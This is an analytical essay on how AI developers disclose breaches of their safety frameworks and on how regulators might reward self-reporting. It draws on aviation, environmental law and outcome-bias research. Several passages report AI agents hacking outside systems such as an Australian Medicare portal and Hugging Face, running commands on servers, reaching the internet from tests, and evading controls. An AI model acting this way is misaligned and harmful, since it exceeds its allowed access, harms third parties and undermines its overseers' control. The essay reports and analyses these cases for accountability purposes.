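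The email was also wrong about credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. But later that month, the company said in a statement that the model had retrieved some, according to a summary in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Its staff may have learned this after sending the email. Still, an agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to change its passwords.

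Some outsiders doubted that there had been a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. If so, the agent may have read the data by following the site's directions. That does not easily explain why it also ran commands and wrote files on the server, as OpenAI later said it had. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

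### Does a prompted disclosure count?

The two companies might not have looked when they did if Hugging Face had not caught OpenAI's agents. Both disclosures can still be considered self-reports, because each company supplied facts that nobody else had and probably would not have found. At an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might not have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

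A prompted disclosure is weaker evidence that a developer monitors itself well than an unprompted one. Anthropic could have searched its transcripts in April, but did so only after a rival's failure showed it what to look for. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is harder to count as a self-report, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. OpenAI added the attacker's identity, which Hugging Face might have worked out for itself.

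The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draws this line in its Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. To qualify, a company must find and disclose the violation before the government or another outsider probably would have done so. It must also report within 21 days of when anyone who works for it first has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI's email about Medicare would have missed the EPA's deadline by at least eight days.

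The EPA's rule also prevents a company from waiting until it is sure. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He conceded that it should have told the affected agencies earlier, even with partial information.

### Eight cases on five points

| Case | Who held the evidence | How long disclosure took | Severity | What is disputed | What changed |
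|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 lapses (self-reported) | Anthropic | Unclear, because it gave few dates | Procedural, mostly minor | Whether the risk was minimal | Three rules relaxed, one practice improved |
| Anthropic's test breaches (self-reported) | Anthropic and Irregular | Six days from discovery, about three months from the earliest incident | Real intrusions | How to describe the cause | Closer monitoring of tests |
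| Medicare portal (self-reported) | Mainly OpenAI | 29 days to tell the agency | Real intrusion | Whether it was a hack | Faster notice, no live internet access in such training |
| GPT-4 in India (alleged) | Microsoft and OpenAI | Months for the test, longer for the missing approval | Procedural | Mainly the facts | Nothing known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report (alleged) | Anyone could check the dates | 22 days for a short report | Procedural | Meaning of the pledges | Google published the report |
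| Timing of the Mythos Preview analysis (alleged) | Anthropic | Key dates still unpublished | Procedural | Both facts and meaning | Rules reworded, main gaps left |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards (alleged) | OpenAI, which published much of it | OpenAI disclosed the gap on release day | Substantive, if the rule applied | Mainly the rule's meaning | No new wording for months |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers (alleged) | OpenAI | Still unknown whether tiers exist | Procedural | Both facts and meaning | No tiers added by September 29 |

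In nearly every case, the developer held most of the evidence, whether it reported the lapse itself or outsiders alleged it. A self-report usually settles the basic facts, so people can move on to causes and blame. Outsiders who allege a breach often cannot establish those facts, as happened when Microsoft at first denied the allegation about GPT-4 in India.

Self-reported lapses were not reliably disclosed faster than externally alleged ones. The quickest disclosure in the table concerns an alleged breach, because OpenAI itself revealed that its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex was inadequate. That case has features of both groups, since the Midas Project based its accusation on facts OpenAI had disclosed.

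Developers changed their practices more after the two disclosures of break-ins than after any of the allegations. This may have little to do with whether the developer or an outsider reported the lapse first. The break-ins had victims and an obvious technical cause, while developers can answer most complaints about wording by revising the text.

The suspicion is mostly wrong about what outsiders allege, since only one of their five allegations concerns a substantive breach. It is more accurate about what developers admit. The 2024 list is the only one of the three self-reports in which a developer admitted breaking its own framework, and those lapses were mostly small. Anthropic and OpenAI presented the later break-ins as incidents, not as breaches of any promise. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex but denied that its framework required anything better.

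Eight cases from four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a single self-report of a substantive breach would change the comparison considerably. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly wrote of the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The cases are also not independent, since the same attack prompted two of the three self-reports.

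### What each side can see

The table also leaves out any lapse that stayed secret. Developers choose what to disclose, and outsiders can allege only what they can detect, so the same company can look quite different in its own disclosures than in outsiders' allegations.

In an invented example, a developer has 80 minor lapses and 20 serious ones. It discloses 40 of the minor ones and 2 of the serious ones, so about 5 per cent of its disclosures are serious. Outsiders look harder for serious lapses and find 4 of each kind, so half of their allegations are serious. Every entry on both lists is accurate, but neither list reflects the true share of serious lapses, which is 20 per cent. Together, the lists omit at least 14 of the 20 serious lapses.

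A developer may leave a lapse out of its own reports for a good reason, such as protecting a victim whose systems are still open to attack, or because the lapse is embarrassing. *AI agent napadl web vlády*, a report in the Czech tabloid Blesk that draws on Reuters, says OpenAI disclosed some incidents late because it had at first decided not to disclose them. This is weak sourcing for a serious claim. Developers do, however, have many incidents to choose from when deciding what to disclose. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had evaded controls or tried to. Most are not known to have caused any harm.

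Outsiders usually start from published documents, so they find more to criticise in developers that publish more, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Counting allegations is therefore a poor way to rank developers by safety.

Some outsiders have evidence beyond the documents, because an agent that attacks someone else's website may leave traces there. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes incidents found by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In late May, OpenAI's agents looked for vulnerabilities in a digital library at the University of New Mexico and in Data USA, a site that presents government statistics. Neither incident had previously been public. OpenAI said it had already contacted both organisations.

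That overlap is mildly reassuring. A developer's own search is probably fairly thorough if outsiders keep finding incidents it has already found rather than new ones. But two incidents are too few to tell, and the method does not cover lapses that leave no trace outside the company, such as a skipped test or an unrecorded determination.

### What a confession should cost

Developers would disclose more lapses if they benefited financially from doing so. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much an authority should fine those who report their own violations. In the paper's model, a company breaks a rule if it gains more from doing so than it expects to pay. If the penalty is *s* and the chance of detection is *p*, it expects to pay *p* × *s*. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and an assumed 10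 per cent chance of detection, the company expects to pay $100,000.

Now suppose the authority offers a lower charge to any company that reports itself. A guilty company will accept if the charge is no more than the $100,000 it already expects to pay.

| Charge for a self-reporter | Does a guilty company report? | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Yes | Weaker, because a breach that used to cost $100,000 on average now costs half as much |
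| $100,000 | Yes, though it gains nothing by doing so | None |
| $400,000 | No | None, but the authority has to find the breach itself |

So the authority can give a 90 per cent discount without encouraging extra breaches. It also saves money, because it no longer has to investigate companies that confess. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

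The discount should shrink as the chance of detection rises. If that chance is 50 per cent, the right charge is $500,000. Kaplow and Shavell apply the same reasoning to criminals. They argue that a criminal who confesses should get a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if they already have a lot. By this standard, Anthropic's disclosure would earn a large discount, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face would earn a smaller one, because the victim was already investigating.

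Kaplow and Shavell also consider an authority that sometimes investigates a guilty company and wrongly clears it. If this happens half the time, the expected penalty in the example falls to $50,000, and the authority can charge a self-reporter no more than that. Awkwardly, substantive breaches would need the largest discounts at any given penalty, because they are the hardest to prove. An authority could avoid this by setting a higher maximum penalty for them or by getting better at proving them.

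Companies also can't report a breach unless they know they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is regulated. OpenAI's position on GPT-5.3-Codex was similar. Reduced penalties will not persuade a company to report itself if it thinks it has done nothing wrong, so clearer rules are needed too.

### Leniency in aviation and environmental law

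American aviation has three programmes that encourage people to report their own mistakes, and each excludes the worst conduct.

| Programme | Who reports | What the reporter gains | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines and other certified companies | The FAA forgoes a fine if the company stops the violation and carries out a lasting fix | Deliberate violations, and violations the FAA already knows about |
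| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees of airlines and other participating companies | Correction instead of punishment | Intentional disregard for safety, crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Confidentiality, and usually no fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, and reporters with a recent violation on their record |

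The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and removes names from reports before sharing them. Pilots are more likely to admit mistakes to NASA because it cannot take away their licences. No organisation has this role for AI. A developer's employees can report to the company, which may be at fault, or to an Attorney General, who may sue it.

These exclusions would suit AI frameworks fairly well. Anthropic could have reported its late evaluations in 2024 without risking a fine, but a developer that knowingly released a model without required safeguards would not be protected. Ambiguous rules would be harder to handle, because the authority would first have to decide whether the developer had sincerely misread them.

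Leniency could still be a mistake if companies confess to trivial violations in order to look honest. Toffel and Short tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a study of facilities that disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy. They found that regulators scrutinized these facilities less afterwards, and that the facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified.

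In an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. This suggests that leniency works best alongside a real chance of getting caught. It also limits how far the results apply to AI, because the facilities in these studies faced inspectors and fairly specific legal duties, while AI developers face no routine inspection and write most of the rules themselves.

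### Is candour punished?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority controls the whole cost of a confession. In reality, customers, journalists and politicians can add to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer loses $500,000 of business if it confesses and $2 million if someone else exposes it. With the same $1 million penalty and 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is 10 per cent of $3 million (the penalty plus the lost business), or $300,000. Confessing costs $500,000 even if the authority imposes no penalty, so the developer stays quiet.

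There is some evidence that disclosing lapses can hurt AI developers. Anthropic had written that its models reached the internet through an open path and did not deliberately try to escape, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had said they "broke out" of their testing environment. OpenAI has faced calls for legal action in Australia over a breach that the government might never have noticed, and California's lawsuit draws on the company's own reports about its agents. Brinsa expects the US Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI developers, to treat system cards and incident logs as evidence. A competitor that never searched its records for lapses would have no such evidence to hand over.

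But much of the anger at OpenAI was about how it disclosed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion unacceptable and was also deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI had waited four weeks and then written to a general inbox. This criticism does not discourage disclosure, because a company can avoid it by disclosing sooner. People who were harmed are also entitled to complain, however honest the company was afterwards. An FAA-style discount would reduce a fine without taking away that right.

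Staying silent is also becoming riskier as groups such as Transluce look for traces of agents' activity. If the chance of exposure in the last example rose from 10 to 20 per cent, silence would cost the developer $600,000 on average. The developer would then do better to confess, as long as the authority charged it less than $100,000.

A legal duty to report would give developers another reason to disclose incidents, because they would face a penalty for hiding them. Australia is considering such a duty for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. The duty's effect would still depend on detection, since a developer that expects nobody to find out can ignore a reporting rule as easily as any other rule.

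The criticism seems to have made OpenAI disclose incidents sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when OpenAI discovered another hack the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

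## Whether a safe outcome excuses a skipped step

Developers that admit a lapse often add that it did no harm, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it judged that all four of its lapses posed minimal risk. This is a good excuse for missing a step that existed only to keep work on schedule, but a poor one for skipping a test, because without the test the developer has no good way to know that its model was safe.

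### Why forgive a harmless lapse

The steps in a safety framework are valuable only for the harm they prevent. A developer tests whether a model can help with bioweapons so that it can keep that help from attackers. If the model could never have given such help, skipping the test did not make the world less safe, and a penalty would punish the developer for a harmless omission.

Penalizing harmless lapses also has drawbacks. Staff who expect trouble over every missing signature will spend their time on signatures, which may leave less time for testing if the same people do both. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its old three-month testing deadline. Developers could also avoid penalties by promising fewer steps.

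Courts have long dealt with this problem. Early in the twentieth century, Missouri's supreme court overturned a rape conviction because the indictment left out the word "the" before "State". Nobody thought the missing word had misled the jury. Under the doctrine of harmless error, American appeal courts now let a conviction stand despite a mistake at trial if the mistake did not affect the defendant's substantial rights. The doctrine is useful because a second trial is expensive, witnesses forget what they saw, and a guilty person may otherwise go free over a technicality.

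The harmless-error rule is the best model for excusing developers, but it comes with conditions. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor had repeatedly told the jury that the defendants' refusal to testify suggested guilt, which violated their constitutional rights. The US Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that these comments had not contributed to the verdict. It couldn't, so the Court overturned the convictions.

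By the same logic, a developer that misses a step should have to prove that the lapse made no difference. Anthropic could do this fairly easily for the 2024 evaluations that it ran late, because it did eventually run them, but it would have to repeat the ones it ran poorly.

Courts also treat some mistakes, known as structural errors, as too basic to be harmless. If the judge was biased or the defendant was denied a lawyer, the appeal court orders a new trial without asking whether the verdict would have been the same, partly because nobody can work out what would have happened at a fair trial. A skipped capability test creates a similar problem. Appeal judges can usually call a mistake harmless because they have a transcript of the rest of the trial, but a developer that skips a test has no result to review.

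Courts use the harmless-error doctrine to decide whether to hold another trial, not whether the judge or prosecutor behaved properly. A harmless error is therefore still an error, and the doctrine at most supports waiving the penalty for a lapse.

### Luck and blame

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed the underlying problem, which they called moral luck, in a pair of papers in 1976. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will have little to reproach himself for, even though he was just as negligent and had no control over whether a child would appear.

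Nagel thought that people believe nobody deserves blame for what they cannot control, yet still blame others for how things turn out. He saw no satisfying way to reconcile the two. A regulator can decide what to do without reconciling them. Even if a driver who neglected his brakes deserves more blame when he kills a child than when he hits nobody, an inspector who learned about the brakes should order the same repair in either case.

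Williams offers more support for excusing people whose risks turn out well. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. The painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed, and Williams argued that only success could justify his choice, so the justification has to come afterwards. A developer could similarly claim that a safe release justified its decision to skip a test.

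But Williams added that even a successful painter might be unable to justify himself to the people he had hurt. Someone who skips a safety step may likewise be unable to justify it to the people who relied on it. If a mechanic skips an inspection and the plane lands safely, the passengers have still taken a risk they never agreed to. Customers who adopt a new model because its developer promised to test it are in a similar position if the developer skips the test.

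The more basic objection to Williams's argument is that a decision has to be judged on what the person knew when making it. A developer that releases an untested model does not know that the model is safe, and a safe outcome does not change what it knew at the time.

### Five experiments on outcome bias

Most people accept this principle when asked, but few follow it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to judge decisions after telling them the odds and the result. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), participants rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

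| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, from −30 to 30, and their future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher |
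| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble on their behalf | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

In the last experiment, some participants put more trust in the worse decision-maker. They read about a student who drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to an ordinary deck for the next draw. Red cards won money, so a student had good reason to switch after drawing black and to stay after drawing red. But of the 29 participants who read that the student won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and only 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

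People who knew about the bias still showed it. After the first experiment, seven of the eight participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count, yet their ratings still favoured good outcomes. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but none of them had.

The first experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, showed each person only one version of a case, and found the bias again.

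These results don't show that outcomes are always irrelevant. Participants in the experiments had all the information the physicians had, but outsiders rarely know what a developer knew. Baron and Hershey accept that when people lack this information, an outcome can be fair evidence of how good the decision was. They point out that governments set up inquiries after disasters but not after policies that turn out well.

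However, a safe outcome is usually much weaker evidence about how careful a developer is than a disaster is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's releases cause harm 1 per cent of the time and a careless developer's 5 per cent of the time. An outsider who doesn't know which kind a developer is might start with a 50 per cent chance that it is careless. A harmful release would raise that chance to 83 per cent, but a safe one would lower it only to 49 per cent. It therefore makes sense to investigate a developer because of an accident, but not to clear one because of a safe release.

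### How near misses lower the sense of danger

A developer's own staff can also draw the wrong lesson from a safe outcome. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In its first study, participants including students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

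In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies, participants made the risky decisions themselves. They used a simulation in which they entered a vehicle's daily operations and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, every participant received the failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Participants who had the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

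Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer and became more willing to take a risk after a near miss, but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. They considered whether participants were rationally inferring from their survival that the danger was smaller, as one might infer from a few red cards that a deck contains many, and found that this explanation did not fit well.

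Normalization of deviance depends on this psychological effect, since a group can get used to a danger only if surviving it reassures its members. The effect may also help explain why OpenAI's staff let the June test run continue, since weeks of misbehaviour by its agents had done no obvious damage. There is no direct evidence that this influenced them, but people in the experiments needed less to be reassured.

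Later research suggests that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, a guide for workplace health specialists, explains that these researchers distinguish between seeing a near miss as resilient, because good work prevented the accident, and as vulnerable, because only luck did. The resilient description makes people take substantially fewer precautions. People given the vulnerable description take about as many precautions as people who never heard of the near miss.

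A developer that describes its lapse as minimal risk is presenting it to its own staff as evidence of resilience. That description is accurate if the safety margin was large, but if nobody measured the margin, the developer may be teaching its staff to take less care next time. Even telling them honestly that luck prevented harm will probably not make them more careful, so the developer also has to change the procedure.

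### How little a clean record proves

Suppose one new model in 50 crosses a danger threshold, and a developer skips the test for ten releases in a row. The chance that all ten models are below the threshold is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. The developer will therefore probably have a clean record and might conclude that the test was unnecessary, even though each new model still has a one in 50 chance of being dangerous.

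An outsider who sees only the record has the reverse problem of working out how high the failure rate could be. If the rate is *p* per release, the chance of 20 releases without harm is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 releases without harm are therefore compatible with any failure rate up to about 14 per cent, or one in seven.

| Releases in a row without harm | Chance of such a record if the failure rate is 1 in 50 | Highest failure rate compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence |
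|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 82 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 20 | 67 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 50 | 36 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 149 | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |

The 14 per cent figure is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But a developer would need about 149 clean releases to show from its record that fewer than one release in 50 causes harm. That is far more than any developer is likely to have before its models change completely.

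The calculation depends on three assumptions, and the record usually proves even less when they fail.

One assumption is that the failure rate stays the same. New models tend to be more capable than old ones, so the chance of crossing a threshold probably rises. Suppose it is 1 per cent for the first release, 2 per cent for the second, and so on. The developer would still have a 57 per cent chance of ten clean releases, so it could well have an unblemished record when it releases its eleventh model, which has an 11 per cent chance of being over the threshold.

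Another assumption is that the releases are independent. If ten of the 20 releases are small updates to the same model, they share most of their strengths and weaknesses, and together they provide little more evidence than a single release.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that every failure becomes visible. A model can cross a threshold without any attacker using it, or an attack can fail for unrelated reasons. If only one in ten models over the threshold leads to visible harm, a developer whose models were all over it would still have a 12 per cent chance of 20 releases without visible harm. Its clean record therefore could not rule out any rate of crossing, even 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

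This is why watching for harm after release is a poor substitute for a test. In the earlier worked example, a model had a 20 per cent chance of being over a threshold, and passing the test lowered that chance to 5 per cent. If the developer skips the test, and a dangerous model has the same one-in-ten chance of causing harm after release, seeing no harm lowers the chance that the model is over the threshold only to about 18 per cent.

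### What each step is for

How far a safe outcome excuses a skipped step depends on what the step was for. Most steps in a safety framework serve at least one of four purposes.

| Purpose | Example | How far a safe outcome excuses missing the step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating staff | A deadline for giving test results to the security team | Mostly |
| Informing others | A model card published at release | Partly |
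| Proving compliance | A signed record of who approved the release | Very little |
| Finding a risk | A test for help with bioweapons | Hardly at all |

A safe outcome excuses a skipped step most when the step only coordinates staff. If the security team receives the results two days late but still has its protections ready for the release, the deadline's purpose has been met. A step that gives someone the chance to stop the work, such as reporting an alert to senior staff, is an exception. Such a step is also a way of finding risks, and a week without incident afterwards does not show that stopping was unnecessary.

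Publishing information late has usually done some harm before anyone learns that the findings were reassuring. Google's late findings about Gemini 2.5 Pro were fairly reassuring, but users had already had to decide without them whether to rely on the model. A safe outcome is a better excuse when few people would have acted on the information than when people were about to rely on the model for something important.

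A record of compliance lets someone check later that the work took place. A harmless release does little to show this, because the same model is as likely to prove harmless after a forged approval as after a real one. Other evidence, such as computer logs showing that staff ran the tests on time, can excuse a missing record. Without such evidence, nobody can distinguish a developer that forgot to write something down from one that never did the work.

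A safe outcome excuses a skipped step least when the step was a test for danger, because the absence of visible harm is little evidence of what the test would have found. If the company runs the test late and the result is well below the threshold, it can argue that the delay did no harm. Drug law is stricter and treats a drug made without the required steps as adulterated, even if the drug itself is sound. That rule makes sense when a later test cannot replace the missing step.

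Many steps have several purposes, and it seems right to judge a lapse by the purpose the developer failed to serve. Anthropic missed only a schedule when it ran its evaluations late, so its excuse is good. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint safety board. Users' apparent safety is a weaker excuse in that case, because the board was supposed to look for problems before anyone used the model.

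Once developers know that nothing went wrong, they will be tempted to claim that any step they missed served only to coordinate work. They could avoid suspicion of doing this by stating each step's purpose in the framework itself. The outside reviewers who check Anthropic's procedures each year could then tell which lapses require a new test and which only need to be recorded.

### Breaking a bad rule and changing it

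Some steps, such as a test that every new model now triggers, may not uncover problems, inform anyone or help people coordinate. Frameworks are new, and developers had to guess which tests would be useful. It can seem absurd to criticise a developer for skipping a step that everyone agrees is useless.

The objection is correct that a useless step should be removed, but a developer can do this openly, by publishing the change and the reason before the next release. People who relied on the step then know to stop, and outsiders can object, since the developer may be wrong about the step being useless. If the developer quietly skips the step, the people who relied on it will go on believing that it took place, and nobody will have a chance to object.

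AI developers can change their safety frameworks openly and fairly easily, because they write the frameworks themselves and SB 53 requires only that they publish and justify a material change. A developer therefore has little excuse for breaking a rule that it could have removed. By this standard, Anthropic should have updated its policy before it replaced its autonomy tests, even if the new tests were better.

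Sometimes there is no time to change a rule. American aviation law lets a pilot depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, and the FAA can then demand a written report. A similar clause would suit AI frameworks, because staff might, for example, need to release a fix for a dangerous flaw before they can finish a full round of tests. To avoid excusing ordinary haste, the clause should cover only true emergencies and require the developer to report each use.

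A developer can also abuse open rule changes by removing a useful rule shortly before it would become inconvenient. Critics raised this worry about Anthropic dropping its promise to define ASL-4. An open change shows only that the developer was honest about the rule. Outsiders still have to judge whether the new rule is good enough, but they can do so because they know about it.

Another argument for following even a pointless step, made in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, is that getting easy things right predicts getting hard things right. According to the post, people who supervise automated AI research will probably have to make much harder judgements than whether a release counts as public, under similar or worse time pressure.

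This is plausible when staff forget a step or run out of time. It is less convincing when they skip a step because they correctly saw that it was useless, since that may show good judgement about risk. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart unless the developer explained its reasons beforehand, as it would have done by openly changing the rule.
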